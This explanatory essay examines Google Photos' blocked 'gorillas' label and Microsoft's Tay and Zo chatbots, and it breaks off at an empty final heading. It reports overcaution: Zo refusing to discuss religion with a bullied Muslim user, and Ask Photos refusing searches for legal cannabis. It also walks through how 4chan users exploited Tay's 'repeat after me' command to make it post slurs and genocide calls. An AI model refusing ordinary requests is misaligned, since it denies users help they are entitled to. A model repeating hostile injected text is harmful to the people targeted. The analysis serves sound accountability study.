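# Google Photos' "gorillas" label and Microsoft's Tay: two early AI failures and how the companies responded

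## What it means to patch an AI system

In June 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google Photos, an app that sorts and searches people's pictures, had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Eight years later, The New York Times searched the app for gorillas and still got no results (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages and, as Fortune (2016) reported, denying the Holocaust. That December Microsoft released a successor, Zo, with heavier restrictions.

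People still bring up both cases in an argument about far more dangerous systems. Some who think about AI risk expect a warning shot, a limited failure that reveals a danger before a much worse one occurs. They hope companies and governments will then change course, but sceptics doubt it. The essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot will often look like an easily patched bug, so engineers will patch it, the public will get used to it, and the danger will remain. Its example is Sydney, the threatening persona that users met in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligent AI, adds that an AI system that fails in a survivable way is almost certainly much weaker than the one to fear, so people can easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

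Google Photos and Tay are useful cases because the companies have responded and there are years of later products to examine. Whether the responses support the sceptics depends on what Google and Microsoft changed, and understanding those changes requires some knowledge of how such systems work.

### From a picture to a label

A label is a word, such as "dog", that an image system attaches to a picture and that users can search for. The system learns to assign labels from examples called training data. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how Google trained such a system for an earlier service, Google+ Photos. Engineers chose about 2,000 classes based on the labels most popular with users, gathered about 5,000 training images per class from the web, and used them to train a convolutional neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers. The early layers respond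 to simple features such as edges, and the later ones respond to whole objects.

The network's last layer assigns the labels. Its input is a list of numbers, h, that record the picture's visual features. Each label has its own list of weights, w, and a constant, b. For each label, the layer computes a total, z = w · h + b, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 1.45 gives 0.81. *Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification* (Chollet, 2016) described this design as the best practice of the time, used at Google among other places, and applied it to 300 million images with about 17,000 labels.

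Most pictures show several things at once, so the labels do not compete. The network computes each score separately, and a high score for "beach" does nothing to the score for "sky". (Chollet thought this a weakness, since beaches and skies tend to turn up together.)

*A Baseline for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2018) explains that most such systems use a further step to turn the scores into a yes-or-no answer for each label, for instance by setting a threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.70 and a photograph of two people on a lawn gets 0.93 for "outdoors", 0.81 for "gorilla" and 0.64 for "person". The app shows "outdoors" and "gorilla". "Gorilla" is a false positive, a label applied to a picture that does not show the thing named. The missing "person" label is also an error, but a much less conspicuous one.

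The Photos app of 2015 very probably computed scores and showed labels in separate steps, because that division is very common. Rosenberg and Chollet were not writing about the app, though, and its details may have differed.

### From a message to a reply

A chatbot can produce a reply in at least three ways. It can send a stored line that staff wrote or that someone typed in an earlier conversation. It can use a learned model, which composes a reply word by word from patterns in its training data. Or it can follow a fixed rule, such as sending a set answer whenever a message contains a certain name. Products often combine these methods. Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive topics, which suggests a fixed rule, but much of its other output was plainly unscripted.

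How staff correct an offensive sentence therefore depends on where it came from. They can delete a stored line or rewrite a rule in minutes, but a learned model has no such line to delete, so they must either retrain it or filter its output. If the chatbot keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft said Tay did, strangers write part of its training data after launch. Microsoft's first statement on Tay, quoted by Fortune, promised only "some adjustments", which could describe any of these corrections.

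### Where a company can intervene

The quickest change is to the displayed output. Engineers can put "gorilla" on a block list, a list of words or topics that they prevent the system from using, showing or answering. For the photograph on the lawn, the app then shows only "outdoors". The network still computes 0.81 for "gorilla", but the app discards the result. The score for "person" is still 0.64, so a search for people still misses the picture.

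Engineers can also raise the confidence threshold for showing a label. If "gorilla" must score at least 0.95 to appear, the false positive disappears, but so does the correct label on any real gorilla that scores 0.90. Google seems to have done something like this in 2020, after its Vision AI service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". According to *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020), the company replied that it had found such errors across a range of skin tones and had "adjusted the confidence scores".

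A more thorough step is to remove the label from the system's vocabulary. Developers also do this for ordinary reasons. Rosenberg's team started with about 2,000 classes and launched with the 1,100 that the network recognised most precisely. But the network computes each label's score separately, so deleting "gorilla" doesn't change the other scores. Nor does it change the earlier layers, which represented two human faces as something close to an ape and could just as easily raise the score for "chimpanzee". That may be why Google's block list grew. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that it also covered "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Users can't tell whether a label has been hidden or deleted. The New York Times (2015) reported that Google had temporarily removed both the label and the ability to search for it, which is consistent with either.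 For a chatbot, the equivalent is a list of forbidden topics.

A company has to change the model or its training data to lower the 0.81 score itself. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people. If they were right, the remedy is to add such photographs, retrain the network and check whether the lawn picture now gets, say, 0.02 for "gorilla" and 0.97 for "person". Retraining is slower than editing a list, and it can unintentionally shift the scores of other pictures. Collecting the data can also cause problems. In 2019, contractors collecting face scans for Google to make an Android feature work better on dark skin reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

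Tests before release determine whether the company learns about the 0.81 before its customers do, though they don't change any scores. The same former employees said that Google had not asked enough staff to try the photo feature before its launch. Some years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, internal tests of the company's Nest security camera showed it mistaking some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the problem before customers had the product.

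Testing is unlikely to catch every offensive pairing of image and label, however. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the label "gorilla" and a photograph of Black people are each harmless, but pairing them is offensive. Testers have to think of such pairings in advance, and they are unlikely to think of them all. Microsoft similarly failed to anticipate the attack on Tay, although it had run stress tests and user studies and installed filters. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research conceded "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

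Finally, a company can hold a product back or withdraw it. If Google had switched off automatic labelling until its engineers were satisfied, nobody would have seen the "gorilla" label on the lawn picture, or the "outdoors" label either. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a plan for handling incidents with the most capable AI models, recommends that developers prepare in advance to restrict a model already in use, for example by barring particular users. The plan leaves out open-source models because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on copies that other people run. Google and Microsoft ran Photos and Tay as services under their own control, so they could have made any of the changes described here.

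### Patches, repairs and the rules behind them

A patch stops a failure from appearing but leaves its cause in place. A repair changes the cause, which may lie in the training data, the model or the testing before release. For example, hiding the word "gorilla" is a patch, while retraining the network until the lawn picture scores 0.02 is a repair. Patch-and-proceed means responding to a failure with a patch and continuing with the product or line of work much as before. The accusation applies only if the company does both. A company that hides a word on the day of the complaint and retrains its model over the following months has made sensible use of a patch.

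How much a patch helps depends on the kind of harm. Representational harm damages a social group's standing through how the group is depicted, rather than by denying its members a job, loan or other resource. Katzman and colleagues count the gorilla label as a clear case because it demeans Black people, whom racists have long likened to gorillas. This harm occurs when somebody reads the label, so it stops if nobody can read it, whatever score the network computes internally.

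That would not hold for a system that acts on its own classifications. Katzman and colleagues contrast photo labels, which exist for people to read, with obstacle detection in partly self-driving vehicles, where the software may steer or brake without human involvement. Blocking a word there would not change how the vehicle drives. Even in a photo app, the patch may leave a less visible harm in place. Katzman and colleagues also describe erasure, in which a system fails to recognise members of a group, for instance by not applying "person" to people in hijabs. The lawn picture has that fault both before and after the patch, with "person" still at 0.64.

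Even after a company repairs the cause of a failure, one can still ask how the cause arose. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, distinguished between correcting an error and questioning the policy behind it. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It corrects an error when it turns on the heat in a cold room, but nobody questions the setting. Argyris called this single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting. He thought that nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, because its purpose is to get the job done within existing policy, and that errors become much harder to correct when the correction would get a person or department into trouble. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris (1991) found the same pattern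 in management consultants, who were keen to improve other things but not their own conduct.

One of his cases closely resembles a patch. The top managers of a large newspaper, who treated one another as rivals, insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the difficult ones remained, hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most opposed addressing the rivalry admitted that it was now harder to deal with.

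The distinction between patches and repairs differs from the one between single-loop and double-loop learning. Adding photographs of Black people to one training set is a repair, but it is single-loop learning because it removes the error without changing the company's rules for assembling data and testing products. A double-loop change would be a new rule, for example that testers must try every image product on people with a wide range of skin tones before it goes on sale. The Nest camera is mixed evidence of double-loop learning at Google. Its testers caught the error, which may mean that testing had improved. But much the same error had appeared in a second product, so Google had not applied whatever it learned about its data in 2015 to the camera in time to prevent it.

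Four questions, put to each case in turn, separate these possibilities.

1. Did the company find the cause? If it did not, any repair was luck.
2. What did it change: the output, the list of labels or topics, the model and its data, the tests, or the decision to release?
3. Could outsiders check the result? A block list makes this hard, because a search for "gorilla" that finds nothing looks the same whether the network scores the lawn picture at 0.81 or at 0.02. As The New York Times observed, Google worked on the technology behind the scenes and never let users judge the improvement.
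4. Did later releases change? A company can repair one product and still launch the next with the same fault.

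## Google Photos and the blocked "gorillas" label

On Sunday, June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, noticed that Google Photos, then about a month old, had started sorting his pictures into labelled groups and had put a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert under "Gorillas". The screenshot he posted on Twitter also showed groups for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* judged that the app had labelled those well, and WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reported that it had also correctly labelled his brother's graduation.

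About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied on Twitter and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours after that, he wrote that Google was working on a fix, and WNYC reported that the company had resolved the matter within 14 hours. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Zunger called the label "100% not OK". He also said it was high on his list of bugs you never want to see. A Google spokeswoman said that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was acting at once to prevent "this type of result from appearing".

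According to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*, Zunger announced on Twitter that Google's immediate action was to remove the label. He also promised longer-term fixes, both to the handling of words that call for care in photos of people and to image recognition itself, such as better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Better recognition would require retraining the network. A language fix could leave the scores alone and hide "gorilla" only when "person" scores above, say, 0.20. The invented lawn picture, with 0.64 for "person", would then lose the "gorilla" label, while a picture of a gorilla alone in a forest would keep it. This patch would be much narrower than banning the word, but it would rely on the network to notice people, which the network did badly here. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it ever built such a rule.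 If it did, it didn't trust the rule enough to bring back the "gorilla" label.

Alciné asked, through the BBC, what kind of images and people Google had used to train the system. He also said that Google had mentioned a stronger effort to recruit people of colour, and that only time would tell whether it happened. Kayser-Bril found in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Black workers' share of technical and management roles at Google and Apple had risen over seven years but was still in the low single digits.

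### Why the app made the mistake

Former Google employees answered Alciné's question about the training images, but they disagree. The two who spoke to The New York Times blamed a shortage of photos of Black people and too little testing by staff. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* attributes the claim about the shortage to Google itself, but the Times got it from the former employees.

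Zunger gave a different explanation in 2017, after leaving the company. He wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races and colours. He said the system confused people with animals more generally, labelling some white people as dogs and seals, but that only one of these confusions repeated an old racist slur. He did add that the usual standards for a good photograph favour white faces. The app's other errors were consistent with his account. The BBC mentioned a report from May 2015 that it was tagging dogs as horses. WNYC noted complaints that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had also mislabelled images, tagging people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms".

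The two accounts could both be true, because a data set can include people of every race and still hold too few pictures of some groups. Both are hard to check, since neither side has given a number, the former employees are anonymous, and Zunger, who had led the work on the product, published no examples of the seals. But in 2015 he promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which implies that the system recognised them less well than others, whatever the reason.

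The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the training data lacked photographs of Black people, Google could add them and retrain the network. If the network sometimes confuses people of any colour with animals, more photographs would make the error rarer, but training would still give no extra weight to labelling Black people as gorillas, which is far worse than the other mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind such apps, told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why specific mistakes were wrong, with thousands or millions of examples. He thought companies using the technology had to deal with the fact that it would make mistakes.

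### What WIRED found in 2018

WIRED tested the app in January 2018, two and a half years after Zunger's promise. It used a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals, and Google Photos did well on most of them, including pandas and poodles. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it* lists baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans among the animals that WIRED could still find. WIRED could also find capuchin and colobus monkeys if it left the word "monkey" out of the search.

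Adding "monkey" to a search for "capuchin" made the results vanish, which suggests that Google was blocking words that users typed, whatever it did with the labels themselves. If the app had failed to recognise monkeys, the search for "capuchin" alone should have failed too. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and had since blocked the other three terms. The spokesperson added that image labelling was still at an early stage and "nowhere near perfect".

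In a second test, WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas. It could find some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", but the rest were hard to find. So the app had attached usable labels to at least some of the photos, but it didn't offer the animals' names as labels.

A third test used more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research. A search for "African American" returned only a photo of a grazing antelope. Searches for "black man", "black woman" and "black person" returned black-and-white photos of people, sorted by gender but not by skin colour. Đuđić Kalinin took this as a sign that Google had restricted racial categories as well. But Google may never have trained the app to use them, and there are good reasons not to sort family photos by race.

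Google blocked the label in its consumer Photos app but not in Cloud Vision, the image-recognition service it offers to other businesses. Cloud Vision correctly tagged a picture of a gorilla with 94 percent confidence. Google therefore had technology that could recognise a gorilla, and leaving the label out of Photos was a product decision.

Cloud Vision's 94 percent doesn't show whether Photos was computing a "gorilla" score and discarding it or had lost the label altogether, because the two products may have used different networks. More importantly, the 2015 network could presumably recognise real gorillas too, so a correct label on a gorilla is not evidence that the network had stopped mislabelling people. To find out whether Google had repaired the fault, somebody would have had to run many photos of Black people through the Photos network with the block switched off, and only Google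 could do that.

### What The New York Times found in 2023

The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, and also tried three rival services. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals. It found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primate it found was the lemur, a much more distant relative of humans.

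| Search in Google Photos | WIRED, January 2018 | The New York Times, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | No results | No results |
| Chimpanzee | No results | No results |
| Monkey | No results | No results |
| Baboon | Found | No results |
| Orangutan | Found | No results |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Found | Not reported |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

The change for baboons and orangutans suggests that Google widened the block after 2018. The two tests differed a lot, since WIRED used 40,000 pictures, giving the app many chances to find a baboon, while The New York Times may have used only one or two. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the newspaper had one picture of each animal and the app missed an ordinary animal one time in ten, it would miss both the baboon and the orangutan by chance about one time in a hundred. Google's own statements also suggest a wider block. In 2018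 it had confirmed blocking only four words, but its spokesman later said that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

Apple Photos worked almost the same way. It found particular animals but not most primates, and a search for "gorilla" turned up only pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple's search therefore accepted the word and looked for it in printed text, so the gap was in the picture labels. The Google search that WIRED tested seems to have differed in this respect. Apple declined to comment, and nobody outside the company can say for certain that the gap was deliberate. It already existed four years earlier, when an iPhone user searched without success for gorilla photos in his collection, as he described in *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019). Apple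 had no public scandal of its own over gorillas, so if it did block the label, it was probably learning from Google's.

The other two services are less useful for comparison. Microsoft's OneDrive found nothing for any animal the newspaper tried. Amazon Photos returned gorillas along with a range of other primates, and its results for other animals were just as indiscriminate. Amazon had evidently not blocked the label, but 44 pictures were too few to show how often its system would make the mistake Google was guarding against.

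### Later errors of the same kind

Google says it did more than block words. Its spokesman told The New York Times that the company had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image data sets. There is independent evidence of at least one effort to collect more varied data. In 2019 Google sent contractors to Atlanta, Los Angeles and college campuses to gather face scans for the facial-recognition software in its Pixel phones. After the reports about homeless people and students, Google suspended the collection pending an internal investigation, according to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019). The scans were for unlocking phones, and collecting them doesn't show that anyone retrained the Photos labeller.

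Because the block hides the results in Photos, the best outside evidence about Google's progress comes from its other products, such as the Nest security camera, which used AI to tell familiar people on the property from strangers. However, the account of the camera's errors in internal tests comes from a single unnamed former employee.

Cloud Vision is easier to examine because anyone can submit pictures to it. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested it in 2020 with pictures of hand-held thermometers. In one comparison, described in a later article by Kayser-Bril, the service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun". When the testers put a light overlay on the hand in the same picture, the label changed to "tool". The overlay left the object, pose and background unchanged, so skin colour was the most likely cause, although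 one altered photo can't show how common the error was. Google responded by raising the threshold for "gun", which makes the visible error rarer but doesn't improve the network's ability to recognise a thermometer in a dark hand.

Kayser-Bril then used cartoon characters to test the "Animal" label, after a Berlin lawyer reported that his iPhone had applied it to pictures of Black people. Apple's software labelled characters with darker skin both "People" and "Animals", but labelled a slightly modified version of the image only "People". Google's Cloud Vision applied the label "Mammals" only to the darker version. In most further trials with cartoons, adding a dark overlay to a character's skin made Google's service label the character an animal. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating.

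The cartoons are weaker evidence than photographs would be, because a network may handle them oddly for reasons unrelated to real faces. Apple's labels were also erratic, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's had seen her children labelled "Animal". Even so, the overlays make it hard to attribute the pattern to chance. They also show that blocking particular words achieves little when a network tends to confuse dark skin with animals, since nobody had blocked "Mammal". Kayser-Bril concluded that Google had yet to address the root cause, but conceded that nobody could identify the precise causes without an independent audit, which slightly weakens that conclusion.

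More data won't necessarily help, either. Developers now often train image systems on huge collections of pictures and captions from the web, and some of the captions are racist. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) examined LAION, a widely used public collection, and found captions containing the word "gorilla" that an automatic detector had flagged as hateful. A network trained on such captions and their images could learn the slur directly, even if the collection includes many pictures of Black people. The paper also calls the Google Photos problem "unsolved" after eight years. That is true of the missing search results, but the paper did not test Google's network.

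Facebook made much the same mistake as Google six years later. In June 2020 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, posted a video on the site about an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men. An automated prompt asked people who watched it whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". The video had been online for more than a year by the time Facebook apologised in September 2021, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Facebook called the prompt a "clearly unacceptable error" and took the whole topic recommendation feature offline while it looked for the cause, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'* (2021). This was more drastic than Google's response, which was to remove one word and keep labelling pictures. But Facebook's feature was also easier to give up, since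 few people would open Facebook for its topic prompts, while automatic sorting was one of the main attractions of Google Photos.

### Searching Google Photos since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a test of the "gorilla" search since May 2023, and Google Photos' search has changed a great deal since then. Google has added Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona. It then built its older "classic" search into the feature because users had complained that simple searches for things like dogs were slow and returned too few photos. Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, still describes the feature as experimental, and users can turn it off and go back to classic search.

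A system like Gemini could in principle make the old block unnecessary, because it can process the whole scene and the user's question, whereas the 2015 network only produced a separate score for each label. But Google could just as easily have carried the block over, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

Complaints from 2026 don't settle whether the block remains, either. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reported that Ask Photos often struggled with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A surviving block would cause that failure, but so would a general decline in search quality, and users also complained that they could no longer search for text within an image. WTOP's *Why Google Photos search feels broken* (2026) attributes the problems to Google's move from matching tags and dates to having AI interpret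 the pictures, which left out matches that the older system would have shown. A convincing test would search a library of known primate pictures for "monkey", "capuchin" and "lemur", a comparison the earlier tests make possible. If only "monkey" failed, a block would be the obvious explanation.

There is better evidence that Google still blocks some words in Photos. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that Ask Photos refused to search for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", even where the drug is legal. A search for "hemp" brought up the expected pictures of cannabis, and "beer", "alcohol" and "cigarette" also worked. As with the capuchins in 2018, the app could evidently find the pictures but was blocking particular words. Android Authority suspected that Gemini's safety filters were treating a search of someone's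 own photos as if it were a request to a chatbot. But the user who first complained said that classic search failed too, which this wouldn't explain.

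## Microsoft's Tay and the chatbots that followed

When Microsoft built Tay, it already had a popular chatbot in China called XiaoIce, launched in 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old female companion. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, and that its success had made the company wonder whether a similar bot would do as well in a very different culture. Tay was its first attempt to find out. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old girl.

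Microsoft never said how much of XiaoIce's software went into Tay. Bishop (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that XiaoIce took some replies from text databases and composed others with a neural network. Its designers had cleaned the databases and the network's training data, and editors had written replies by hand to keep the bot from saying anything offensive. The designers described these safeguards in 2018, though, so Tay may not have had all of them. XiaoIce also had a block list. Lui (2016) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that Microsoft acknowledged the filtering in November 2016 but would not say whether it covered politics.

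According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians. The company also filtered the bot, tested it on users and prepared canned answers for some topics. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives the example of Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft had therefore considered which topics might cause trouble, but apparently not the Holocaust. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

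### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went live on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. That day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that the more people talked to Tay, the smarter it would get at speaking to them in a "more appropriate" way. Microsoft had taken the bot down by the time Walker (2016) quoted the remark the next day.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), Tay had more than 50,000 followers and posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 tweets a minute over roughly 16 hours.

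Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, started a thread about Tay on the first day and tried to provoke it. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, later pieced together what they did. For almost six hours, the users got some laughs but little else. Then someone noticed that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and about five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board.

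Tay went on to post racial slurs, praise of Hitler, abuse of feminists and a call for genocide. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts. The newspaper also suspected that staff had begun to steer the bot. Users had been trying to teach Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed largely at women in the games industry, and at first Tay seemed to go along. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with a few almost identical condemnations. Staff may have added these replies during the day, or the replies may have been there from the start, like the ones on Garner. Tay then signed off, saying it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline.

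### Repetition or learning?

Accounts of Tay often fail to distinguish between two explanations for what went wrong. The simpler one is the "repeat after me" function. When a user typed the command and a sentence, Tay posted the sentence under its own name. The model didn't need to learn anything to do this, and engineers could have stopped it by removing one rule. The Washington Post attributed many of the worst posts to this function. A screenshot that left out the user's command would make it look as though Tay had generated the sentence itself.

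But repetition can't explain all the posts. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum took this as a sign that Tay had picked up the trolls' language and was now using it unprompted. Thomas thought it was ordinary chatbot nonsense, from a program that had found Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism close together in a large body of text. Thomas's explanation seems at least as likely. Plenty of public text mentions Hitler, so Tay could have produced this reply, and its Holocaust denial, even if no troll had ever spoken to it.

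It is also unclear what "learning" meant in Tay's case. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each of them. If that was all it did, a troll could spoil only the replies they received. One user's slurs could turn up in another user's conversation only if Tay drew its replies from a shared store of past messages or Microsoft kept retraining the model on new ones.

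Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) write in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* that each conversation with Tay went into a database and that the model trained itself on it. But they were relying on published accounts, and they get some details wrong. For example, they write that Tay went from friendly to hateful "in minutes", although the posts they reproduce as evidence are more than twelve hours apart.

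Security specialists often class Tay as data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a system later misbehaves. PromptRiskDB reproduces the entry on Tay from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this entry, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data towards racist language, which Tay then used unprompted with innocent users.

For that to be true, the repeated sentences must have entered the data Tay learned from, and Tay must then have become more likely to produce similar ones for people who hadn't asked for them. Thomas at first believed the sentences had entered the data, but he changed his mind within hours because he could find no later posts that reused them. This is weak evidence, since Microsoft had been deleting posts. Checking the second condition would require comparing Tay's replies to ordinary users before and after the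 attack, and only Microsoft had the records to do that.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who drew attention to the function at the time, rejects the poisoning account. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Ottenheimer endorses Thomas's argument that the command was a leftover rule from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, or a similar library, and that proper quality checks would have caught it. This is an inference from Tay's behaviour, not its code. Still, "poisoning" wrongly describes the posts that Tay merely repeated, and it remains unproven for the others.

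Microsoft's statements don't settle whether Tay learned its offensive replies or repeated them on command. In its first statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), the company linked the inappropriate replies to the bot's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, sent to eWeek, a spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the repeat function. Microsoft never disclosed which of the two caused the replies, how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive, or whether the model was changing while people talked to it.

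### Lee's apology

On March 25 Lee apologised for the tweets and accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He attributed them to a coordinated attack and said Microsoft was working to address "the specific vulnerability" it had exposed. The Washington Post pointed out that he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

If the vulnerability was the repeat function, removing it would have fixed the cause of many of the worst posts, but not the Gervais reply or any tendency to pick up abuse from users. Lee acknowledged a wider problem, writing that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" and that Microsoft couldn't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. He thought some of that learning would have to happen in public.

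*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) identifies further gaps in Microsoft's apology, which leaves unclear whether the developers knew of the vulnerability before the launch, how closely they were watching Tay, and whether they shut it down because of its posts or the public reaction to them. Tay was posting 100 tweets a minute, so staff could hardly have read each one before it appeared unless Microsoft had slowed the bot down.

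Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent", which was more demanding than fixing one bug. But he gave no test for this, and the company alone would decide when it had met the condition.

### The return on March 30

Tay returned to Twitter five days later and repeatedly posted the message "You are too fast, please take a rest". Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described it as stuck in a loop and talking to itself. The message looks like a stock reply for users who write too quickly. Tay's posts included its own username, so it may have looped by treating each one as a new message to answer. Reuters' *Microsoft chatbot returns to life, spews spam* (2016) reported that Microsoft then made the account private.

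Microsoft told reporters that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Bishop instead writes that Microsoft released a "patched" version and the same behaviour surfaced again. His claim about the behaviour is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. Meyer noted at the time that Tay was not posting racism or misogyny, though it did claim to be smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft was working on the bot that week, so the version that went live may well have contained some changes. But Bishop offers no evidence that the company meant to release it, and Rivas and colleagues also call the release accidental.

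Even if Tay's return was an accident, it reflects badly on Microsoft, because five days after Lee promised greater caution, its staff were testing Tay in a way that let it post publicly. The episode also can't show whether the changes worked, because Tay was back too briefly, and repeated itself too much, for anyone to try the original attack properly.

Microsoft didn't slow down its work on chatbots, though Tay never officially returned. Hours after the second failure, the company presented "conversation as a platform", a plan to make bots a common way of using software.

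### Zo

Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, at first only on Kik. This was safer than Twitter because only one person would see an offensive reply in a private chat. Zo also had a much broader block list than Tay. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that it refused to discuss Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. Asked about Donald Trump, it said that people "can say some awful things when talking politics", according to Fortune (2016). If a user kept pressing, Zo could end the conversation with "im better than u bye".

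The block list made Zo rude to people who had done nothing wrong. For Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a reporter told Zo, "I get bullied sometimes", and Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the reporter wrote, "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo said that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo was evidently reacting to the mention of a religion, regardless of what the user was saying about it, although it accepted Christianity as a topic.

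The list also did not always work. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in a conversation about healthcare and had commented on the capture of Osama bin Laden. A filter that looks for forbidden words in the user's message would miss cases like the Quran remark, where the bot raises the forbidden topic itself. Microsoft would also have had to check Zo's replies before sending them. The company said it had taken action to eliminate such behaviour, but Quartz found the clumsy refusals still in place a year later.

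Xuedong Huang, one of Microsoft's senior AI engineers, told a conference in March 2017 that the company had not done "a super, super good job" with Tay and was doing much better with its successor, Zo. He was right by the most obvious measure, since Zo ran for more than two and a half years without another failure on Tay's scale. Microsoft then shut it down in stages, starting with its social media accounts in March 2019 and ending with GroupMe that September.

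### What else changed at Microsoft

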